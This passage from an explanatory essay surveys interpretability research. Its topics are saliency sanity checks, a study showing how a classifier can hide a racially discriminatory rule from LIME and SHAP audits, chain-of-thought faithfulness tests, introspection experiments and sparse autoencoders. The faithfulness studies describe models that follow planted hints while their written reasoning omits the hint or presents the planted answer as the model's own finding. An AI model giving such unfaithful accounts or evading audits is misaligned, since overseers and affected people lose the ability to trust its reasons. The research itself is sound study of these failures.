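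Rudin's second point, which I find more persuasive, is that an explanation can agree with the model almost everywhere and still be false about how the model works. The example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS does not appear to be linear. Suppose the real score rises steeply for the very young and then levels off. A straight line can't follow that curve, and because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a race term can make up some of the difference. The fitted model would then predict the scores quite well using race, even if COMPAS never uses it.

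COMPAS could have treated black defendants unfairly without using race as an input, but the remedy would depend on how it computed its scores. Someone who relied on the linear model would look for a race variable to delete, and there might not be one. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

Rudin also shows two heat maps from an image classifier for the same picture of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. Such a map may correctly show which parts of the picture the network's output is sensitive to, but it can't explain why the network chose one label over the other. Demonstrations usually show only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see the similarity.

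### Three results that shaped the dispute

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this worry in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that depends on that learning should change completely. Maps from plain gradients did change, but maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. These maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People had found them convincing because they traced the object's outline, which is in the picture regardless of what the network has learned. The test can only rule methods out, because a map that changes with the weights may still be wrong.

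LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial inputs, made by replacing parts of a real record, and many of these look unlike any real person's record. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, showed how to exploit this. The team trained a detector to tell artificial records from real ones and built it into a classifier. The classifier applied a discriminatory rule, such as deciding by race alone, to real records and a harmless rule to artificial ones. LIME and SHAP then largely described the harmless rule. An honest developer's model is unlikely to contain such a detector, but the result matters for audits because the company under audit usually builds the model.

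Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved the most general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. For example, two models might score applicants on the share of their credit limit in use, with both comparing the applicant to a baseline of 40 percent.

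| Share of limit in use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (baseline) | 50 | 50 |
| 85% | 30 | 0 |
| 94% (applicant) | 10 | 10 |

Completeness requires the same attribution of −40 points in both cases, because nothing else differs between the applicant and the baseline. Paying off a little debt would add 20 points under model A and subtract 10 under model B, but no one can tell from the attribution whether it would help the applicant.

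According to the theorem, if the class of possible models is rich enough to contain pairs like A and B, no rule for interpreting this kind of score can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but scorecards built so that more debt never raises the score do not, because that requirement excludes model B. The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP may do better on a particular network, but the user would need other evidence that it does. SHAP is still correct that the gap between this applicant and the baseline is 40 points.

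The same paper contains the best reply to the pessimists. Once someone has stated a question, they can often answer it by running the model. An auditor who wants to know what happens at 85 percent can enter 85 percent. On this view, scores are a quick way to find candidates, and interventions are the way to choose among them. Tigges and colleagues tested their neuron descriptions in this way, so they could state how much of a neuron's effect a short description misses. The main limitation is that each run shows only what the model does with the input tested, so an auditor who never tries 85 percent will not discover the dip in model B.

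### Reasons the model writes itself

A language model can also explain its answer in words, which are much easier to read than a list of Shapley values. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers could check such an explanation against the model's computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, tracing its internal features showed a calculation running in parallel with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

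Unlike an explanation written after the answer, a reasoning model's chain of thought comes before the answer and can at least influence it. To test whether the chain of thought is faithful, experimenters ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the experimenters check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

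Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, but their written explanations never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, using six types of hint, and found that the models usually did not mention the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to twelve models with openly available weights and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer.

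| Model | Test | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young, 2026 | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young, 2026 | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young, 2026 | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young, 2026 | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Young, 2026 | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young, 2026 | 39.7% |

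The two rows for DeepSeek-R1 show why the table is not a reliable ranking of models. Young worded the hints more explicitly, used a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement, and may have tested an updated version of the model. Even within Young's study, two ways of judging the same cases gave averages of 69.7 and 82.6 percent. The rate also depended on the type of hint, but hardly at all on model size. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning only 35.5 percent of the time when the prompt said they had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, compared with 79.4 percent when it said the answer came from unauthorised access.

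Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that follows it, using a cruder keyword count. About 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Someone who sees only the final answer therefore usually won't learn about the hint. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but it may be missing simply because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

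### Is an omission unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these rates don't show that chains of thought are unfaithful. A few paragraphs of text can't record everything in a large distributed computation, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false, and the reasoning it includes may still have led to the answer.

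They offer three pieces of evidence, mostly from small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. First, they took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases, so some of those chains had influenced the answer. A different test makes the model unlearn single reasoning steps. For one model, it found at least half of the chains it could evaluate to be faithful. Second, they sampled many chains of thought for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of sixteen samples mentioned it rose to nearly 90 percent for one model but stayed below 50 percent for the other two. Third, they found that part of a hint's effect on the answer passes through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

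This shows that the text often contributes to the answer. I am less convinced that it explains the answer faithfully. A user normally sees one chain of thought, not sixteen, and extra samples hardly helped with hints hidden in metadata or visual markers. If an unmentioned hint acts through the reasoning, a reader would also want to know that it shaped an argument that appears to stand on its own.

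Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to disclose every critical cause of the answer, though not every step of the computation. Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness as separate from faithfulness. If a user asks "Why C and not B?", the answer is the hint, because without it the model would have said B. An explanation that omits the hint doesn't answer that question, even if everything it describes happened.

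### When the model has to write it down

Omission is difficult when a model has to write out intermediate steps and read them back to solve a problem. Some problems require this because a model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a hint which requires such work will show up in the text, but they tested only Google's Gemini models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated the test on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

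The researchers' simple hint is a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. Their complex hint is a small sum, such as "(X + D) mod 4". With the letters numbered from A = 0, this is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and so points to option C. The researchers counted how often each model followed a hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option without a hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but its reasoning almost always stated them explicitly.

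The experiment can't separate two possible causes of the fall. The model may be unable to work out the hint without writing, or it may be less likely to act on a hint once it has written it down. Models also differ in what they need to write out. Most needed to write out a multiplication of large numbers to get the hint right, whereas Opus 4.8 did almost as well without doing so. As models become able to do more reasoning without writing it out, fewer of their reasons will have to appear in the text. It is somewhat reassuring that the models mostly wrote out their work even where they could have skipped it. In these harder tests, the rate at which they followed the hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30 percent. But Dhoot and colleagues note that the models do this out of habit rather than necessity, and that training could remove the habit.

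They also saw the habit change during the training of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from several stages. After training on example answers, the model often described switching to the hinted answer: it calculated C, noted that the metadata gave B, and chose B. Its reasoning did not disclose the hint in 43 percent of the cases in which it followed one. After the next stage, which trains on preferences between pairs of answers, the figure was 57 percent, and the model tended to work backwards from the planted option and present it as its own finding.

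Most of these hints sit in the prompt, but a deployed system may fetch the information that sways it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave fifteen open models clues to a user's political or ethical leanings, then asked for a view on something like a county vote about resettling refugees. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer matched the user's leaning, all fifteen models were less likely to mention in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor it if the clue came from the tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The problem was also worse when the models had to infer the leaning from raw emails or browsing history. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. A lender whose model looks up the applicant's file through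 a tool should therefore expect the model's stated reasons to be less faithful than tests with hints in the prompt suggest.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that its method achieves a perfect score on the hint test, provided that the model always gives the same response to the same prompt and that a second model correctly recognises whether an explanation cites the hint as a reason. One general way to get such a result is to delete whatever the explanation doesn't cite and ask again, so that an uncited hint can no longer influence the answer. This makes the explanation true by changing the answer to fit it, which is just as good for many purposes.

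Few people who rely on chains of thought take such precautions. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and estimated that 21.7 percent had a central claim that depends on the chain of thought being faithful. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 had such a claim.

### Can a model report its own internal state?

A model might leave out a reason because its training doesn't reward mentioning it, or because the model cannot access it. To tell these apart, experimenters need to know what is in the hidden state, which is easiest if they put it there themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a direction that represents bread. He then added this direction to the hidden state while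 asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20 percent of trials. It had to report the injection before the word appeared in its output, so it could not have inferred the injection from what it had written. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In 100 control trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

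Later experiments suggest that the ability is shallower than it looks. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 percent of trials at the best layer, but it named the right concept in no more than 14 percent at any layer. Three quarters of its specific wrong guesses were "apple". Under one injection setting, it also claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 percent of the time. This rate is well below its rate of reporting injections, but high enough to make any single report doubtful.

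Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged. Two open models that had passed the original test often labelled these trials as injections too. The models could not distinguish the prompt manipulation from injection even when "manipulation through the text" was offered as a separate answer. Their success on the original test may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd.

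That sensitivity does seem to have a real mechanism behind it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces it in the open model Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to a disturbance and switch off a default "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. When the researchers disabled the model's tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 percent. How much a model reports thus depends partly on how its developers have trained it to talk about itself. By contrast, in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), researchers injected a pain state that changed a model's behaviour and that they could train the model to name without error. Yet when they simply asked, the model reported the state almost no more often than in matched controls.

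Other tests give more favourable results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour. The model did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that it had access to information not available from outside. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports similar access in frontier models, though the ability does not transfer easily between tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that such access is possible for some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

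None of this is enough for an explanation, because the model would also have to name what influenced it, and naming the influence is what models do worst in these experiments. If a lender asks why the letter cites card balances, the answer "something influenced me" is no use, even if it is true.

### When "illusory" is the right word

Critics sometimes call all of these explanations illusory. That is fair when an explanation would have looked the same even if the model had worked differently. Examples are a heat map that stays the same when the network's weights are destroyed, and a fluent argument for option C that gives no sign that a planted answer led the model to choose it. It is also fair to say that a user has only the illusion of an explanation if nobody has checked it, since a false explanation can read as well as a true one.

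An explanation made after the fact can be broadly right, and the lender can check it if it makes a definite prediction. Suppose the chatbot says it refused the loan because of the 94 percent figure for card balances. The lender can change the figure to 30 percent, leave everything else alone and generate 200 more letters. If 180 of the original 200 letters blamed card balances and only 15 of the new ones do, the stated reason was broadly right about this file, even if the model can observe little of its own workings. If 170 of the new letters still blame card balances, the reason was false. The lender can learn this from the 400 letters without examining the inside of the model, but still would not know what the model did with the figure, or whether the same reason would hold for a very different applicant.

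## Can reverse engineering explain a trained language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, for example to find out what the model does with the 94 percent figure before it produces the word "balances". Researchers split a network into pieces, work out what each piece does, and test their explanation by altering the pieces. In recent years they have mostly trained a second network to find the pieces.

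### Two ways to find features

A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite a hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies $h$ by a matrix to get one score for every feature in the dictionary. The autoencoder keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

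$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts both matrices to make the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, as small as possible. (Some versions penalise high scores instead of fixing $K$.)

Suppose the autoencoder has already found the directions of the three features stored in two dimensions, and that $K = 1$, so it keeps only one score. A file that contains only debt is stored as (1, 0) and gets scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The autoencoder keeps the first score and returns (1, 0), which is exactly right. A file with both debt and late payments is stored as (0.5, 0.87) and gets scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. If the autoencoder keeps the score for debt, it returns (0.5, 0) and loses the late payments.

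In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of realistic size for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each had 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 allowed to be active at a time, and took about 12 hours to train on a single chip with 500 million tokens of text. Training rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, and doesn't test whether the original model uses a feature for anything. After training, a person or another language model labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common.

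A transcoder has nearly the same design but a different task. It receives the input $x$ of a feed-forward step and has to predict that step's output $y$:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

An autoencoder describes the network's state at one point, while a transcoder imitates part of the network's computation. Researchers can therefore replace the feed-forward steps with transcoders and follow how one feature affects the next.

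### From Dallas to Austin

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic did this. The team used a variant in which each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token.

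To explain one output, they run the model on the prompt and record which features are active. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each position draws on each earlier token. Once these are fixed, the total input $z_t$ to a later feature $t$ is a plain sum over the earlier features $s$:

$$z_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. Each term becomes an arrow in a diagram called the attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the output token. In an invented example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has an input of 10, of which 4 comes from features for Texas, 3 from features for naming a capital, 1 from features for Dallas and 2 from an unexplained remainder. The sum holds only for the prompt being analyzed.

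A full graph can have millions of arrows. The team's software removes about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". According to the graph, Haiku both worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, and used a link between Dallas and Austin absorbed from its training text. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin", and weaker arrows ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

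The graph describes the transcoders, so the team tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

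The swap is good evidence that the model represents the state as a middle step. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt would also have produced "Sacramento", but would have done so whether or not the model represented the state.

### The other three quarters

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in those they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

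Part of the trouble is that transcoders are imperfect copies. In Haiku, their normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward steps in a smaller 18-layer model with transcoders, its most likely next token matched the original's in about half the cases, on a set of prompts that left out the easiest ones. When the team studies a single prompt, it adds whatever the transcoders missed back into the graph as "error nodes". This guarantees that the graph's output matches the model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right.

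Error nodes have no label and no incoming arrows, so tracing stops when it reaches one. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, but almost all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also don't explain how attention patterns form, because the method holds them fixed. When Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it chose B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because that happened in the attention patterns. A model writing a refusal letter may well rely on the same kind of selection when it picks one reason from ten facts.

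The features can also be too narrow. The team found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but there wasn't one.

Even the successful interventions are fairly lenient tests. The researchers usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. They also tend to push features to the negative of their normal value instead of to zero, which may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own. The general effect of an intervention is also easier to predict than the exact result. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91.

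A broader comparison gave similar results. The team made the same change in the graph's version of the model and in the real one. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but the discrepancies grew with every further layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable about neighbouring steps than about long chains of steps.

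### Features in a random network

Adebayo's team had tested heat maps by destroying what the network had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the open Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on the hidden states of both the trained and the random networks.

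They scored each feature by how well a language model could recognise its examples from a short description, much as Tigges's team had scored neurons. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. A random network writes nonsense, so its features' scores could not have reflected anything it had learned to do.

The likely reason is that even a random network turns a given word into similar numbers each time. An autoencoder can pick up that pattern, and "fires on the word 'bank'" is an easy description to confirm. When the researchers gave each word fresh random numbers at every appearance, scores fell nearly to chance. They also found that the number of different tokens that set off each feature rose in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect of more abstract features, but not in random networks.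 So autoencoders find something extra in a trained network, although the standard score largely fails to measure it.

Korznikov and colleagues put random numbers into the autoencoder instead. They first tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial hidden states, each made by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions, so that they could check how many of the true features each one found. All four had the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the hidden states, but three found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features and the best found 43 percent. Nearly all the features they found were common ones, so a search for a rare but dangerous feature may miss it.

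They then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with ones whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Near-random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for descriptions of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

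The last row is the most worrying because it comes from an intervention. The test might try to make the model place Paris in Japan instead of France without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The near-random features did this just as well. The test trains a filter to choose which feature values to swap, and with tens of thousands of features to choose from, the filter may find a workable combination in almost any dictionary.

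"Near-random" overstates how random the directions were, though. Each could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to the starting point. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation reconstructed fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Learning the directions therefore helps, but partial learning is enough for nearly full marks. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against autoencoders. They did not try transcoders.

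### Checking against known neurons

In October 2026, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested an autoencoder and a transcoder on a language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. The output of a feed-forward step is therefore exactly a sum of 8 known directions. The researchers gave both methods the correct dictionary size and $K$, then measured how close the nearest learned direction came to each true one.

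The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder (an angle of about 45 degrees) and 0.465 for the autoencoder (about 62 degrees). The nearest match among 8,192 random directions in the same space would average roughly 0.23, so both methods did better than chance, but neither recovered the neurons exactly. The transcoder also scored higher with other values of $K$ and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity.

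Many different sets of directions can add up to nearly the same output, so an autoencoder can reproduce the output without finding the right set. A transcoder must also predict from the input which features will be active, which rules out many of the wrong sets. The autoencoder can therefore do worse even though its job is easier, since it receives the output it must reproduce, and in this model that output really is a sparse sum.

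The experiment is the best reason to prefer transcoders, but it covers only one layer of a five-layer model that writes simple children's stories. For a large chatbot, there are no known correct answers to check transcoders against, so nobody can say whether they do better or worse than 0.709.

### Doing without a dictionary

If learned features are this uncertain, researchers could return to the model's own neurons. Most had assumed that a circuit of neurons would be far too large to be useful, and Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with a benchmark on subject–verb agreement. Given a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to prefer "does" to "do". If a circuit is good, the model should still prefer the right verb when all the neurons outside the circuit are fixed at their average values, and should lose that preference when the circuit's own neurons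 are fixed instead.

About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both conditions, which is the main basis for the team's finding that neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage, partly because researchers measured the combined output of a feed-forward step, after the neurons' contributions had been mixed. Measuring each neuron before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap, and it needs only one backward pass through the network instead of ten.

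The team then repeated the Dallas example. Their software picked out 257 neurons. From these, the team chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups much like Anthropic's. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron's activation could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

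Analysing neurons directly requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features clearly better than neurons, but they compared them only with neurons above an activation threshold, which Arora and colleagues argue was not a fair test. It is still unclear how much a learned dictionary adds. However, Arora's team concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also counted connections, they needed about 100,000 to preserve just over 80 percent of the behaviour.

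### Taking the weights apart

Features and neurons describe what is active on a given input, but the computation itself is in the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study led by the company Goodfire, divide each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Piece $c$ measures how strongly the input vector points along $V_c$ and writes that amount in the direction $U_c$. The goal of training is that only a few pieces matter for any given token and the others can be removed in any combination. An adversarial search tries to find the combination whose removal does the most damage.

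That requirement addresses a weakness of simpler tests. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the logit for "balances" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes them together would make both seem irrelevant, even though removing either one alone changes the logit by 5.

The team applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It produced about 10,000 pieces that the model uses, and the model needs 205 of them for an average token. Unlike transcoders, the method also covers the attention layers. For example, one pair of pieces makes the model attend to the previous token. The researchers also edited some weights by hand, which had the intended effect on how the model predicts emotions.

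The decomposition is far from exact. Using only the pieces rated important for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 percent of its training. In an earlier project, replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder reduced the same measure to 10 percent, though such comparisons between models are rough. The decomposed model held up tolerably against 20 steps of adversarial search, but after 160 steps its predictions were almost unrelated to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every possible attack, so it is unclear how bad this is.

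A May 2026 forum post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. This is still a forecast, because the largest models are thousands of times bigger than the one the team decomposed. The team also expects the method to have trouble if a layer contains many circuits that are all used on every token, because it separates circuits by when they are needed.

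In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic were more cautious about where this kind of work leads, describing their method as a stepping stone that something quite different would probably replace. Their most consistent finding was complexity. Even for simple prompts, a faithful description seemed to need an overwhelmingly large graph, which fits the argument that an exact account of a model cannot be short. Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more basic doubt in a footnote, where they point out that one first has to accept that a realistic network has true mechanisms to find. On this evidence, people can expect tested accounts of particular behaviours, covering a growing share of the network, but not a complete account that anyone could read.

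### What the lender could conclude

Suppose a team traces the word "balances" in the refusal letter to a group of features that it labels "heavy debt". The team replaces those features with a group labelled "late payments", and the model now writes a letter that gives the late payment as the reason for refusal. The lender can conclude that, on this file, something in the model's internal state distinguished debt from lateness and that the choice of word depended on it, a conclusion the lender could not have drawn from the 400 letters.

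The team can't conclude that "heavy debt" is one of the model's own units, since a near-random dictionary can also pass an editing test. It also can't conclude that this was the only route to the word. Haiku had a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the path through Texas, and a stock phrase might similarly have contributed to the word in a refusal letter. To find out how much, the team would have to block each route separately and then both together.

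The swap also covers only one file. If the team repeated it on 100 randomly chosen files and it worked on 90, the lender would have reasonable evidence about similar files and an estimate of how often the explanation fails. Ten examples that the team chose because they worked would be much weaker evidence.

Claims that something is absent are the hardest to support. The lender may want to know that the model never uses an applicant's nationality. A graph without a nationality feature is weak evidence of this, because the influence could be in an error node, in the frozen attention patterns, or among the nodes the software removed. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues say that if a safety audit using their present methods found nothing wrong, that would be only modest evidence that the model is safe. The lender would learn more by changing the nationality in several thousand files and comparing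 the letters.

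## Can a language model be made to work through named concepts?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders look for features in a finished model, and researchers name the features afterwards. A developer can also start with the names and train the model to use them. This is one of five families into which Gao and colleagues sort designs for interpretable language models:

- Functional transparency makes the model's formula readable, for example as a sum of curves with one curve for each input.
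- Concept alignment ties internal variables to ideas that people can recognise and name.
- Representational decomposability splits the internal state into separate parts, such as one vector for each sense of a word.
- Explicit modularisation divides the network into specialist modules, with a router that picks the ones to use.
- Latent sparsity induction trains an otherwise ordinary network to use few connections or activations.

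The families overlap. Concept alignment comes closest to what the lender wants, because its explanations arrive in words.

### The concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck for classifiers in 2020. As Madsen and colleagues describe it, one part of the model, $\phi$, turns the input $x$ into scores $c$ for a list of named concepts, and a second part, $\psi$, predicts the label $y$ from those scores alone:

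$$x \xrightarrow{\phi} c \xrightarrow{\psi} y$$

Each training example must be labeled with the correct concepts as well as the correct answer. If $\psi$ is a weighted sum, the network scores each concept and $\psi$ adds up the weighted scores, as in a scorecard.

Suppose the network scores a loan file 0.9 for "heavy debt" and 0.4 for "recent lateness". If the weights are −3 and −2, debt contributes −2.7 and lateness −0.8, for a total of −3.5. A loan officer who knows that the late payment was the bank's own mistake can set the lateness score to zero, which changes the total to −2.7.

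A strict bottleneck discards everything the list of concepts leaves out. That may be tolerable for a model that only accepts or refuses loans, but a language model also has to get grammar and spelling right, and no practical list of labels covers everything it needs for that. In 2024 Aya Ismail and colleagues extended the design to generative models by adding a second channel, which learns its own unlabelled concepts. A training penalty pushes the directions of these concepts towards right angles with those of the named ones, so that the two channels carry different information.

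The model could end up relying mostly on the new channel. A less visible problem, which also affects classifiers, is concept leakage, where a named concept's score carries information unrelated to its name. Suppose the network gives "heavy debt" a score of 0.90 for indebted applicants who paid on time and 0.92 for those who paid late. Anyone reading the scores would see heavy debt in both cases. But if the second part of the model multiplies the score by −100, the difference of 0.02 puts the late payers 2 points lower, and the explanation attributes those points to debt rather than to late payment.

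The score in this example still correctly predicts what happens when someone edits it, but its name is wrong, or at least incomplete. Koh's team dealt with leakage by training the two parts separately and giving the second part the true labels, so it never learned to use such hidden differences.

### Labels for eleven billion passages

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer. Its co-founder Julius Adebayo had led the sanity checks on heat maps. Steerling is a diffusion model that writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and the model repeatedly fills in the position with the highest-confidence prediction until the block is complete.

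To train it, the company needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. Madsen and colleagues found no suitable list of concepts, so they built one with a system called Atlas. They first cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. Mistral-Small, an open language model, tagged each chunk with its subject, purpose and tone. One passage about a cartoon, for example, received the tags "fishing-techniques" and "lighthearted".

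This produced 14 million different tags. The team grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. Another 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment brought the library to 33,732 entries. A smaller model then learned to assign these labels and applied them to the whole training collection, about 11 billion chunks.

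Some of the labels fit the text only loosely. When Mistral rated the smaller model's choices on text held back from training, the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present and 2 means it is weakly or tangentially present. People who rated small samples at earlier stages of the pipeline gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's. Even so, Steerling learned many of its concepts from passages that only touch on them.

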